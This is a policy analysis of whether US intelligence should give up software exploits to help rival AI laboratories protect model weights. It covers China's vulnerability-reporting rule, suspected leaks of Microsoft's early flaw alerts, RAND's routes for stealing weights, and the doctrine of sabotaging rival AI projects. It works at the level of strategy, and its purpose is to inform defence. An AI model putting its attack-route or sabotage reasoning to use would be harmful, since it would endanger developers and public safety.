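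TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk* (2025) reported that every version of the toolkit up to 1.17.7 had the flaw, so a cloud company using it in Shanghai needed the same update as one in Seattle. Nobody seems to have published which Chinese developers ran the toolkit or how soon they updated it, but any that put Nvidia chips on shared machines had the same reason to update quickly as American companies did.

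Suppose the NSA had found this flaw in 2024 and used it to read a Chinese developer's files on a shared cloud. American developers who rented shared machines would have been open to the same attack by anyone else who found the flaw. If the NSA had told Nvidia, the patch would have protected those developers. But Nvidia has to announce its patches publicly, so the agency would have lost its access to the Chinese cloud as soon as that cloud updated.

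The patch helped some developers more than others. A developer with its own data centre and no other tenants already had less to fear from a malicious container. The patch did nothing for a developer that used only Huawei chips, and it took no access away from a spy inside that developer's network.

### What the spies lose, and when

When the United States decides to protect its own laboratories by fixing a flaw in a product that Chinese laboratories also use, it gives up the ability to exploit that flaw against them. The patch also protects Chinese developers as a side effect, but the NSA loses nothing more as a result.

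The agency also keeps its access until the target installs the patch, which can take a long time. In October 2026, PHP's developers fixed two critical flaws known together as PHP2Shell. A week later, American owners had patched more than a quarter of about 14 million exposed services, while Chinese owners had patched 4 percent, according to figures from the internet-scanning company Censys cited in Che's *Why the Cyberpocalypse Might Hit China Harder*.

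These figures are rough because Censys relies on the version number each server reports, and some Linux suppliers fix a flaw without changing that number. More than 60 million PHP services worldwide don't report a version at all, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). About three quarters of the identifiable PHP installations in China also run old versions, The Tribune reports. The oldest versions have no official patch, and moving to a newer one can break a website. That may explain much of the gap between the two countries.

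Who runs the server seems to matter at least as much as the country it is in. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* followed nearly 88,000 websites after the fix. On five networks where the hosting company installs updates for its customers, 96 percent of the sites had a fixed version within two days. On cloud servers that customers update themselves, only 13 percent had one within two days and 23 percent after two weeks.

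An AI developer with a full-time security team, whether Chinese or American, should install patches much faster than the average website owner. But if a Chinese laboratory did take two weeks to update, American spies would have two more weeks of access, and the equities board would have no say because the vendor already knew of the flaw. Thieves would have the same two weeks and could study the patch to find the flaw. Slow patching is mostly bad for a government that wants to keep the laboratory's model weights away from terrorists.

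A flaw in Huawei's chip software is an easy case for secrecy, because hardly any American laboratory would be safer if Huawei fixed it. Some exceptions exist because American companies have offices in China and suppliers in countries that buy Huawei equipment. The main argument for telling Huawei would be that a thief could use the flaw to steal a dangerous Chinese model and then use the model against Americans.

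An intrusion can require flaws in both the shared and separate layers. An intruder might use one exploit to get through a Chinese firewall and then need a Linux flaw to take over the server behind it. If the United States discloses the Linux flaw, the NSA loses the second step but keeps the first, and it may find another way to take over the server. A patch for shared software can therefore make a rival's laboratory harder to steal from without shutting American spies out.

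### China's 48-hour rule

Before a patch exists, news of a flaw is mainly useful to the vendor and to hackers. In China, the government also has a legal right to much of that news under a rule that three agencies issued on 12 July 2021 and that took effect that September.

The main duty falls on companies that provide software or hardware, according to *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, a law firm's summary by Duan and Xie (2021). A provider that learns of a flaw in its product must verify it, start fixing it, and report it within two days to a platform run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It must also warn the suppliers of any faulty component and the customers who need to act. A provider that refuses to comply can be fined up to 500,000 yuan (roughly $70,000).

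Researchers may not publish a flaw before the provider has dealt with it, unless they go through the provider and two ministries. They also may not give unpublished details to anyone overseas except the product's provider. A Chinese researcher can therefore report an unpublished Windows flaw to Microsoft, but not to a colleague at an American university.

Accounts differ on who has to report to the ministry. ITPro wrote that anyone in China who finds a flaw must tell the government. In Duan and Xie's summary, people who aren't providers are only encouraged to do so. The best-known case came in late 2021, when a researcher at Alibaba found a very serious flaw in Log4j, free code used all over the internet, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba, and Che describes the suspension as a punishment. Alibaba sold cloud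 services that presumably contained Log4j, so it may have had a provider's duty to report. Whether or not it did, other Chinese companies had good reason to conclude that the ministry expects them to report flaws.

Suppose an American official privately warned a Chinese AI laboratory about an unpatched flaw in vLLM. If the laboratory distributes software that includes vLLM, it would probably count as a provider and have two days to report the flaw to the ministry. If it only runs vLLM on its own servers, the written rules require it to check and repair the flaw, but after what happened to Alibaba, it might well tell the ministry anyway. The official would therefore have to assume that the warning would also reach the Chinese state.

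China gives defensive reasons for the rule. According to Mok's (2021) summary in *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, the rule is meant to get flaws patched promptly, publish them in a reasonable way and help users protect themselves. A 2019 draft, which appears in DigiChina's *Translation*, listed similar aims. Other governments also want early reports. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets a 24-hour deadline, though only for flaws that attackers are already using.

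Che also reads the rule as an answer to the NSA. On this reading, Beijing saw less sense in letting Chinese hackers give their best finds to American companies after the Snowden leaks showed that the agency was collecting flaws in products that Chinese offices and phones depended on. This motive does not appear in the rule's text, but it fits the timing of other measures. Chinese teams disappeared from the big international hacking contests in 2018, after the government stopped them from travelling.

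### From the industry ministry to the Ministry of State Security

The main evidence that spies see the reports comes from *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council that used Chinese regulations, membership lists and procurement papers to trace where the reports go. China's industry ministry must pass the flaws it receives to the police ministry and to CNCERT, the national emergency response team. CNCERT shares its database of flaws with a group of "technology collaboration organisations", which are supposed to use it to protect customers.

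One of those organisations is the Beijing office of the 13th Bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Another is Beijing Topsec, a security company that has worked for the Chinese military. Cary and Del Rosso connect it to the hack of Anthem, an American health insurer. Flaws that companies must report by law can therefore reach people whose job is to break into foreign networks.

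The study shows that State Security has access, but not how it uses that access. Only Chinese nationals with a Chinese phone number can log in to the industry ministry's platform, so Cary and Del Rosso couldn't see how much detail the platform passes on or how fast. They also didn't trace any single report from a vendor to an attack.

Other evidence makes it more likely that spies use the reports. State Security runs a separate database to which companies must submit flaws as a condition of membership. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found signs that the agency had delayed publishing serious flaws there while its hackers used them. State Security later removed the historical data from the database's website. In 2022 Microsoft noted that Chinese groups were using more zero-days and thought the new rule was a likely cause, but it had less than a year of data. The U.S.-China Economic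 and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) stated without qualification that State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government.

That separate database had 151 member companies by 2023. Cary and Del Rosso calculated that together these companies employ at least 1,190 people to look for flaws and supply at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. They added up the minimum requirements for membership rather than counting real reports, so the true totals could be higher or, if the agency doesn't enforce its requirements, lower.

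The evidence on flaws in industrial equipment is more suggestive. CNCERT's database published a few hundred of these flaws a year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022, the first full year of the new rule. If the ministry had been telling vendors about the flaws it received, patches should have followed, and the database should then have published the details. One foreign company told Cary and Del Rosso that it was reporting flaws in its products to the ministry but hearing nothing back about flaws that others had found in them. This is only one anonymous company, and some of the missing flaws may have been waiting for patches, but the evidence is hard to reconcile with a system meant mainly to get flaws fixed.

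There is also a defensive case for the system. If Chinese security companies can read the reports, they can start blocking attacks before a patch exists, which American companies usually can't do. One of the ministry's databases, for mobile apps, has a team that helps companies repair their products. Cary and Del Rosso concede these benefits but doubt that defence is the main purpose. They cite figures from 2018 and 2019 showing that vendors took only nine days to patch a flaw after receiving a report, which they think is too little time for a government to do much.

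Nine days is also little time for spies to build an exploit and choose targets. The vendor already knows about most of the flaws reported under the 48-hour rule, so State Security usually gets only a temporary head start. That head start grows when vendors fall behind on fixes, as Microsoft did with SharePoint in the spring of 2026, so a rule that gave Chinese hackers about a week in 2021 could now give them months.

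### The SharePoint attacks of 2025

The best-known dispute over early notice also concerned SharePoint. Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), Microsoft tells security companies about flaws before it releases its monthly patches, so that their products can block attacks from the first day. In 2025 the program's members included at least a dozen Chinese companies.

Microsoft told members of its early-notice programme about two SharePoint flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July 2025, according to Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro, quoted in Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. By 7 July attackers were trying to exploit the flaws. Microsoft released the first patches the next day, but they didn't fully fix the flaws. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities*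 (2025) blames two Chinese state groups and a third group, probably also based in China, that began installing ransomware on 18 July. By the time Microsoft issued fuller patches, the attackers had broken into more than 400 organisations, including the agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons.

Microsoft investigated whether a MAPP member had leaked the details, as Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025) first reported, citing unnamed sources. Childs thought a leak was the most likely explanation. The timing supports that view, because attackers who struck before the patch came out can't have learned about the flaws by studying the patch. FDD (2025), an American think tank that favours a hard line on China, says Chinese companies were among those Microsoft alerted.

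In 2012 Microsoft expelled Hangzhou DPTech, a Chinese member of its Active Protections Program (MAPP), for breaking its confidentiality agreement (*MAPP Update*, 2012). In 2021 Microsoft suspected at least two other Chinese members of leaking flaws in its Exchange email servers. A Chinese espionage group then used those flaws around the world.

But Microsoft has never published what its SharePoint inquiry found. A spokesman said only that there were "multiple working theories on the cause", according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025). The attackers could have found the flaws independently or stolen the details from Microsoft or a researcher. How much notice a member had also depends on which alert it got. A Chinese company that heard on 24 June had 13 days before the first known attacks, while one that heard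 only on 7 July had a few hours at most.

The PHP flaws show why an early-warning list shouldn't be blamed too quickly when attacks precede a patch. Amazon recorded attempts to exploit the flaws on 17 October 2026, four days before the patch. PHP's developers didn't alert the makers of related software until 20 October, so that alert can't have been the source. Amazon couldn't tell how the attackers had learned of the flaws. Attacks before a patch are now common enough that timing alone is much weaker evidence of a leak than it would have been a few years ago.

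### Microsoft's limits on Chinese members

Microsoft changed the programme in July 2025 without saying that anyone had leaked. It stopped giving sample exploit code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. It said these members would get a general written description instead, at the same time as the patches. The programme's current rules allow them general information six hours before the patches. Other members get 24 hours' notice, or five days' if they have a strong record.

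Microsoft now restricts what it tells all Chinese security companies, without needing proof that a particular one misbehaved. Even an honest company might have to answer to its government. Dakota Cary, who co-wrote the Atlantic Council study, called the decision a "fantastic change" for that reason.

One drawback is that the Chinese members' customers, some of whom may be AI developers, now get protection later than American companies' customers do. Those members included Venustech and NSFOCUS, two of China's oldest security companies, which have large businesses abroad. Mei Danowski, who writes about Chinese cybersecurity, said in The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) that it was reasonable for Microsoft to include them if they weren't under sanctions.

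Six hours' notice may still be too much. AI agents can now develop exploits from small hints, so leaving out the exploit code protects less than it did when Microsoft wrote the new rules. But six hours leaves little time to attack many targets, and everyone else gets the patch that same day.

Limits like these can withhold from China only what it doesn't already know. In June 2026 the Chinese security company 360 announced an AI tool for finding software flaws. The company said the tool had found 3,432, of which Chinese authorities had confirmed 105, according to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Its founder, Zhou Hongyi, said China risked "one-way transparency" if Americans could scan Chinese systems with models like Mythos and Chinese companies had nothing similar. He said such tools were useful for both defence and attack. If 360's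 tool finds a flaw in Linux or Nvidia's software, Chinese law allows and encourages the company to tell the maker but doesn't require it.

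## Whether helping a rival's AI developers means giving up exploits

Suppose the United States wants to stop terrorists from stealing a dangerous model from a Chinese AI laboratory, so it offers to help the laboratory protect the weights. American spies might object that the help would cost them their own ways into foreign computers. Their objection rests on four premises:

1. The laboratory runs a product that the spies can attack with an exploit they hold.
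2. The help can work only if somebody closes the flaw behind that exploit.
3. Closing the flaw also ends the exploit against every other target.
4. The spies have nothing to replace it with.

If all four are true, the United States can't help without losing intelligence. Nobody seems to have published the argument in this form. It is a reconstruction of what an intelligence official might say, and most of the evidence about it comes from work on other questions.

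The spies very probably hold an exploit for something the laboratory runs, since developers in both countries depend on Linux and many use Nvidia's software. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 specialists to study how thieves might copy a leading model. The researchers expect capable attackers to have several unreported flaws at any one time, and they list the VEP as one way states get them. But an exploit for a product won't always get the spies into the laboratory. Many Linux exploits, for example, work only for someone who can already run programs on the machine.

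### Stealing weights without a zero-day

The claim that help is useless unless it closes one particular flaw is much weaker. RAND lists 38 ways to get at a model's weights, in nine groups:

| Group | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a zero-day |
| Stealing or guessing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee out of a password |
| Undermining the access controls | 4 | Planting a back door in the login system |
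| Going around the main defences | 3 | Finding a second, badly guarded copy |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Rebuilding a model from its answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that leak from equipment |
| Physical access | 7 | Breaking into the building |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with code the company uses |
| People | 5 | Bribing or blackmailing an employee |

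Only two of the 38 attack routes RAND lists are explicitly about zero-days. Some others can involve a secret flaw, such as an attack on the login system or on the software that runs AI models. Even if all of those are counted, about 30 routes don't need one. That figure is an inference, because RAND doesn't sort the routes this way.

Intruders often break in without a zero-day. They got into the password manager LastPass by exploiting a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer, more than two years after a patch was released. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through access the company had given an outside contractor. The group apparently needed no secret flaw to reach the model, though reaching a model isn't the same as copying its weights.

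Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extended the RAND study to the ideas behind AI models and found 44 ways to steal those ideas. The specialists they consulted thought human routes, including careless talk, were highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to leading states. Weights should be easier to guard in this respect, because a file of several terabytes can't be passed on in conversation the way a training method can.

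An intelligence official could fairly reply that a thief needs only one route. RAND similarly warns that strong defences against one group of attacks don't make up for gaps in another. A laboratory with excellent staff vetting might still lose its model weights to someone with the right Linux exploit.

The answer to that reply is to design the laboratory so that one exploit isn't enough. RAND describes five levels of security. The third is meant to stop criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorists and disgruntled employees. It requires two independent layers of defence because, even at this level, RAND assumes that some attackers have zero-days. Its main theme is giving attackers less to attack, and RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said that with a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". The fourth level, for most operations by leading state hackers,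 requires four layers, and the fifth, for those states' top-priority operations, requires eight.

Limiting how fast data can leave the servers is one such design. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes. A thief who can send out one gigabyte a second needs about 33 minutes to copy them. If the hardware allows only 100 kilobytes a second, the copy takes about 231 days. The limit slows the copying whichever flaw the thief used to get in, so the defenders don't need to be told about the flaw.

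Limiting outgoing data is harder for a model that serves the public, because its servers must send out many answers and a thief could hide pieces of the weights among them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends checking users' identities, monitoring traffic, and letting a message leave only if it matches an incoming request. Some of RAND's specialists thought output limits were extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would fail and interfere with legitimate work. Anthropic does limit outgoing data, so at least one leading company thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

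Leading AI companies could still improve their security a lot without learning about any zero-days. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly RAND's third security level. IAPS's *After Mythos* gives a worse assessment, with most still vulnerable to highly capable criminals as well as states. There seems to be no comparable public assessment of Chinese laboratories, but they are unlikely to have done everything on RAND's list already.

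### Which kinds of help put exploits at risk

Different kinds of help have very different effects on the spies' exploits. The sorting in this table is inferred from how each kind of help works.

| Help | Example | Effect on the helper's exploits |
|---|---|---|
| General guidance | Use hardware security keys; let fewer people touch the weights | Closes no secret flaw, but may end an operation that relied on a stolen password |
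| Designs that isolate the weights | A separate network; a cap on outgoing data | Can make an exploit useless against the weights, but leaves it working elsewhere |
| Money or tools for the laboratory's own bug-hunting | An AI scanner; salaries for researchers | May uncover the same flaw, and a patch then ends the exploit everywhere |
| Naming a specific flaw | A report to the vendor | Ends the exploit wherever someone installs the patch |

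Telling a rival's AI developers about a specific flaw is the only kind of help that deliberately discloses one. A state could help in other ways without putting any flaw before its equities board, though it might still lose some exploits as a result.

General guidance gives away the least, and much of it is already public. Engineers in Beijing can read the RAND report for free. Advice about one laboratory's own mistakes would be more useful, and the VEP wouldn't restrict it, because the charter doesn't count a misconfigured device as a vulnerability. But such advice could expose an American operation even if it disclosed no flaw in a product. If an American official told the laboratory that a certain server had the wrong settings, the laboratory's staff would ask how the official knew.

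If the laboratory moves its weights to a separate network, American spies can no longer reach them with an exploit for the office computers. They can still use the exploit to read the office email and to break into a foreign ministry that runs the same software. This is a good trade for a government that cares more about stopping others from stealing the weights than about copying them itself.

Helping the laboratory find flaws is riskier for the spies, because the helper can't choose which flaws turn up. An AI scanner that searches the laboratory's copy of Linux might find one that the NSA is using. The laboratory could report it to the maintainers, and the NSA would lose the exploit. Under China's reporting rules, the Chinese government might also learn of the flaw first and use it against American companies.

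A scanner is also useful to attackers. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) argue for shaping access to AI so that defenders gain more than attackers do. Besides tools that find flaws, they want tools that write patches, sort reports and keep track of what an organisation runs. These would be better to give a rival's laboratory than a scanner, because they help it deal with known flaws and are less useful to its government's hackers. Ee and Kraprayoon discuss defenders at home and in allied countries, though, and don't propose giving the tools to rivals. They also stress that organisations need staff and money to use them.

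More ambitious help puts more exploits at risk. At RAND's fourth security level, a company's security team should be able to discover zero-days, and at the fifth it should actively search for crucial ones. Helping a Chinese laboratory reach the third level might lose the NSA very few exploits, but helping it reach the fifth would mean paying for a skilled team to search for the flaws that American spies depend on.

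Governments could also try to deter thieves without closing any flaws. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for the United States to commit to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, if another state steals American model weights or attacks American AI infrastructure. Washington could threaten the same penalties against anyone who stole a Chinese model. This might discourage a government or a company, but terrorists have little to fear from sanctions. The United States would also find it awkward to punish others for stealing weights if its own spies did the same.

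### Fixing the laboratory without fixing the product

A laboratory can sometimes protect itself from a flaw without the vendor fixing it for everyone. If the flaw is in a feature the laboratory doesn't need, its engineers can turn the feature off without telling the vendor, and the exploit still works against other owners who leave the feature on.

The American government once protected a product against a method of attack while keeping the method secret. In the 1970s it was preparing the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher for general use. By 1974 IBM had discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to break ciphers, which the NSA already knew about. According to RAND, the NSA used this knowledge to strengthen the standard without revealing that it had done so. Academics didn't publish the technique until the late 1980s. Until then, people who used the standard were protected against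 it, and the NSA could presumably keep using it against other ciphers.

That precedent fits new designs better than software already in use. The NSA could improve the cipher before anyone depended on it, and the change didn't reveal to outsiders how the attack worked. A private patch for the laboratory's copy of Linux would show its engineers almost exactly where the flaw was, and even an instruction to turn off one feature would be a hint. The spies would be safer if they included the instruction in a long list of sensible changes, most unrelated to any flaw they held.

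The laboratory would have good reason to distrust private advice from a rival's intelligence agency. RAND notes that the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, which sold encryption machines, and weakened its products so they could read customers' messages. A Chinese engineer might suspect that an American patch had been weakened for the same purpose. Published designs that the laboratory can check and build itself would be easier to accept, and they also put fewer American exploits at risk.

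When spies do lose an exploit, they can often replace it with another exploit, a stolen password, or a human source. The replacement might take months and might not reach the same targets. Recruiting people could be especially difficult. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold judges that Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones. So an exploit will sometimes be irreplaceable, but the agency that holds it should have to show that.

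The case for disclosure is also weaker when the NSA can easily replace the exploit. If the laboratory has so many flaws that the NSA can find another within a week, fixing one does little to protect the weights. Disclosure helps most when the flaw is one of the few that a terrorist group could exploit and the NSA can still get in using methods beyond the group's ability.

### What a promise to secure the weights would require

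A government that agreed to help "secure" a rival's model weights could be promising very little or a great deal, depending on the agreement's wording. No such agreement seems to exist, so the interpretations below are inferences.

The narrowest commitment would be to help the rival's laboratory reach a stated standard, such as RAND's third security level. The United States could keep that commitment by providing public guidance, designs and money, without revealing any software flaws. The laboratory might remain vulnerable to American spies even if both sides kept all their promises.

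A promise to warn the laboratory of threats would go further. If the NSA saw criminals preparing to attack the laboratory through a certain flaw, it would have to say so. It might be able to do this without describing the flaw, but a useful warning could still reveal how the NSA had learned of the attack. The case for telling the vendor about the flaw would also be very strong by then, since the criminals already knew about it.

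A promise to make the weights safe from everyone would have to cover American spies too. To keep it honestly, the United States would have to disclose every exploit that could help someone reach the weights, including new ones its hackers found later. Even then, it couldn't guarantee that the weights were safe. RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach the highest of its five security levels, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. RAND also noted that companies are much harder to protect where the local intelligence services use the power of the state against them, so no American promise could cover theft by the Chinese government.

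Even under a narrow agreement, Chinese negotiators could ask whether the Americans knew of any open way into the laboratory. If the Americans said yes, the laboratory would start searching for it. If they said no and a leak later proved them wrong, the agreement would probably collapse. The two governments could avoid this by agreeing at the start that neither has to answer questions about its own intelligence operations. The agreement should also name the thieves it is meant to stop.

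### Adding a stolen model to the calculation

Neither the U.S. government charter's list of questions nor IPCO's account of the British process mentions the security of a rival's AI developers. Charlet and colleagues called for other countries to set up equities processes. They expected governments to share what they knew about flaws with like-minded states and doubted that Russia or North Korea would even discuss the trade-offs.

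The American list isn't exhaustive, so the board could consider a rival's security directly. It would be more natural to count the rival's weak security as a potential harm to Americans. One of the charter's questions is what could happen if someone exploited the flaw, and the answer could include an attack on the United States with a stolen Chinese model.

To see how much this could matter, suppose the laboratory uses the office router from the earlier examples. A hostile group that finds the flaw has a 1 in 50 chance of using it to steal the weights, and the stolen model would then do $10 billion of damage in the United States. The expected extra loss is $10 billion divided by 50, or $200 million. The board had been comparing intelligence worth $2 million a month with a possible loss of $300 million. Now keeping the flaw for another month is worthwhile only if

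2 > (300 + 200) × p

where p is the monthly chance that a hostile group finds the flaw. The break-even chance falls from 0.67 percent a month to 0.4 percent, or from 7.7 percent a year to 4.7 percent. At Ablon and Bogart's lower estimate of rediscovery, 5.7 percent a year, the board would have kept the flaw before. The expected loss is now about $2.4 million a month, so it should disclose.

All of these figures are invented, and the result changes with them:

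| Assumptions | Possible loss | Value of intelligence per month | Break-even chance per year | Decision at 5.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No danger to the rival's weights | $300 million | $2 million | 7.7% | Keep |
| Theft of the weights adds $200 million | $500 million | $2 million | 4.7% | Disclose |
| Theft is half as likely, so it adds $100 million | $400 million | $2 million | 5.8% | Keep, narrowly |
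| Isolating the weights cuts the added loss to $20 million | $320 million | $2 million | 7.2% | Keep |
| Theft adds $200 million, but the flaw also gives warning of dangerous AI projects | $500 million | $3 million | 7.0% | Keep |

If the chance that someone else finds the flaw is 5.7 percent a year, an added loss of about $110 million is enough to change the decision from keeping the flaw to disclosing it. With $10 billion at stake, a 1 in 90 chance that the finder steals the weights is enough to produce that loss. This counts only theft that disclosure would prevent, so the added loss would be smaller if the thief could bribe an engineer instead or if the laboratory never installed the patch.

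If the higher estimates of rediscovery are right, the board would disclose the router flaw anyway. The danger to a rival's weights therefore affects the decision mainly in close cases, which may be rarer if AI has made rediscovery more common.

Isolating the weights makes theft less likely, which removes most of the extra reason to disclose the flaw. An intelligence agency that wanted to keep its exploit would therefore have a reason to support this kind of help. Other owners of the same router model would remain exposed, and the board would still have to count their losses.

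### The case for keeping access to a rival's laboratory

The table's last row assigns the intelligence a higher value because access to an AI laboratory can reveal more than ordinary secrets. American spies might learn that a Chinese laboratory was about to train a model able to design weapons, or that it had lost control of one. An early warning could give Washington time to raise the matter with Beijing or prepare defences.

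Spies could also check whether a rival was cheating on an agreement to limit certain kinds of training. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, mention AI-assisted inspections of data centres and ways to verify where chips are, but say this work is at an early stage. Until such methods are ready, hacking may be one of the few ways to check. However, a government that uses what it learned by hacking to publicly accuse its rival may have to reveal how it knows.

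In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give access to rivals' systems a larger role. They expect that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, could dominate everyone else. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and fear of sabotage would discourage states from trying. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could start with hacking and escalate to physical attacks on data centres.

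That threat works only if each side's AI projects stay open to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that neither could escape retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their AI projects against sabotage in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. A government that accepted this would be very reluctant to help a rival fix its security flaws.

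Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that AI progress has no line as easy to recognise as a nuclear launch. A state could rebuild a damaged data centre or move the work elsewhere. It could also threaten to retaliate, and the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* likewise questions whether sabotage could stop progress and whether anyone could monitor the proposed limits.

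Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the limits don't have to be precise. They suggest fully automated AI research as one activity that should provoke sabotage, and expect such research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They also argue that a threat can be useful even if the other side goes ahead, because that side has to spend money on defences instead of research.

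Spying may also give a less reliable warning than its supporters hope. Arnold notes that DeepSeek's R1, a model built at much lower cost than American ones, surprised senior American officials in January 2025. An agency can count chips and still miss a better training method, and a laboratory that expects spies can plant false documents. The rival also can't easily tell whether a spy is watching its progress or stealing its work, so spying could provoke the kind of crisis it was meant to prevent.

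Others would rather make AI projects less fragile. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the American AI industry to be able to keep operating through an attack, so that attacking it is less tempting. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes restraint and resilience on both sides instead of threats of preventive war. If they are right, better security in a rival's laboratory could make both countries safer, and losing the exploits would matter less.

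### Watching a laboratory while its weights are safe

Even supporters of sabotage want some protection for a rival's model weights. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to be secure against terrorists but don't ask for security against superpowers. They also cite the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States paid to secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons after 1991. The United States did this for its own safety, since a stolen warhead could have ended up anywhere.

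Spies who want a warning need to know what the laboratory is planning, how far it has got and what worries its staff. Much of that is in messages and documents, so they usually don't need the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a zero-day exploit for the iPhone or for Slack, a workplace messaging program, is enough to spy on AI projects at most companies. It follows that American spies could still read engineers' messages even if the laboratory kept its weights on an isolated network, although Hendrycks and colleagues don't draw that conclusion.

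It is harder for a government to help a rival's AI developers and still be able to sabotage their models. To corrupt a model during training, a hacker has to reach the machines that train it, and the designs that keep thieves away from the weights would often block the hacker too. An exploit might also fail when the government needed it, because a vendor could patch the flaw at any time. A state that relied on one exploit to deter its rival could lose the deterrent through a routine update.

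The compromise of keeping terrorists out but letting foreign spies in also depends on the spies being more skilled, and AI is narrowing that gap. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that models anyone can download trail the best ones by about eight months. A laboratory that can stop criminals this year may need much stronger defences to stop them next year, including its own search for zero-days. Those defences would also keep out many American spies, even if the United States never disclosed a flaw.
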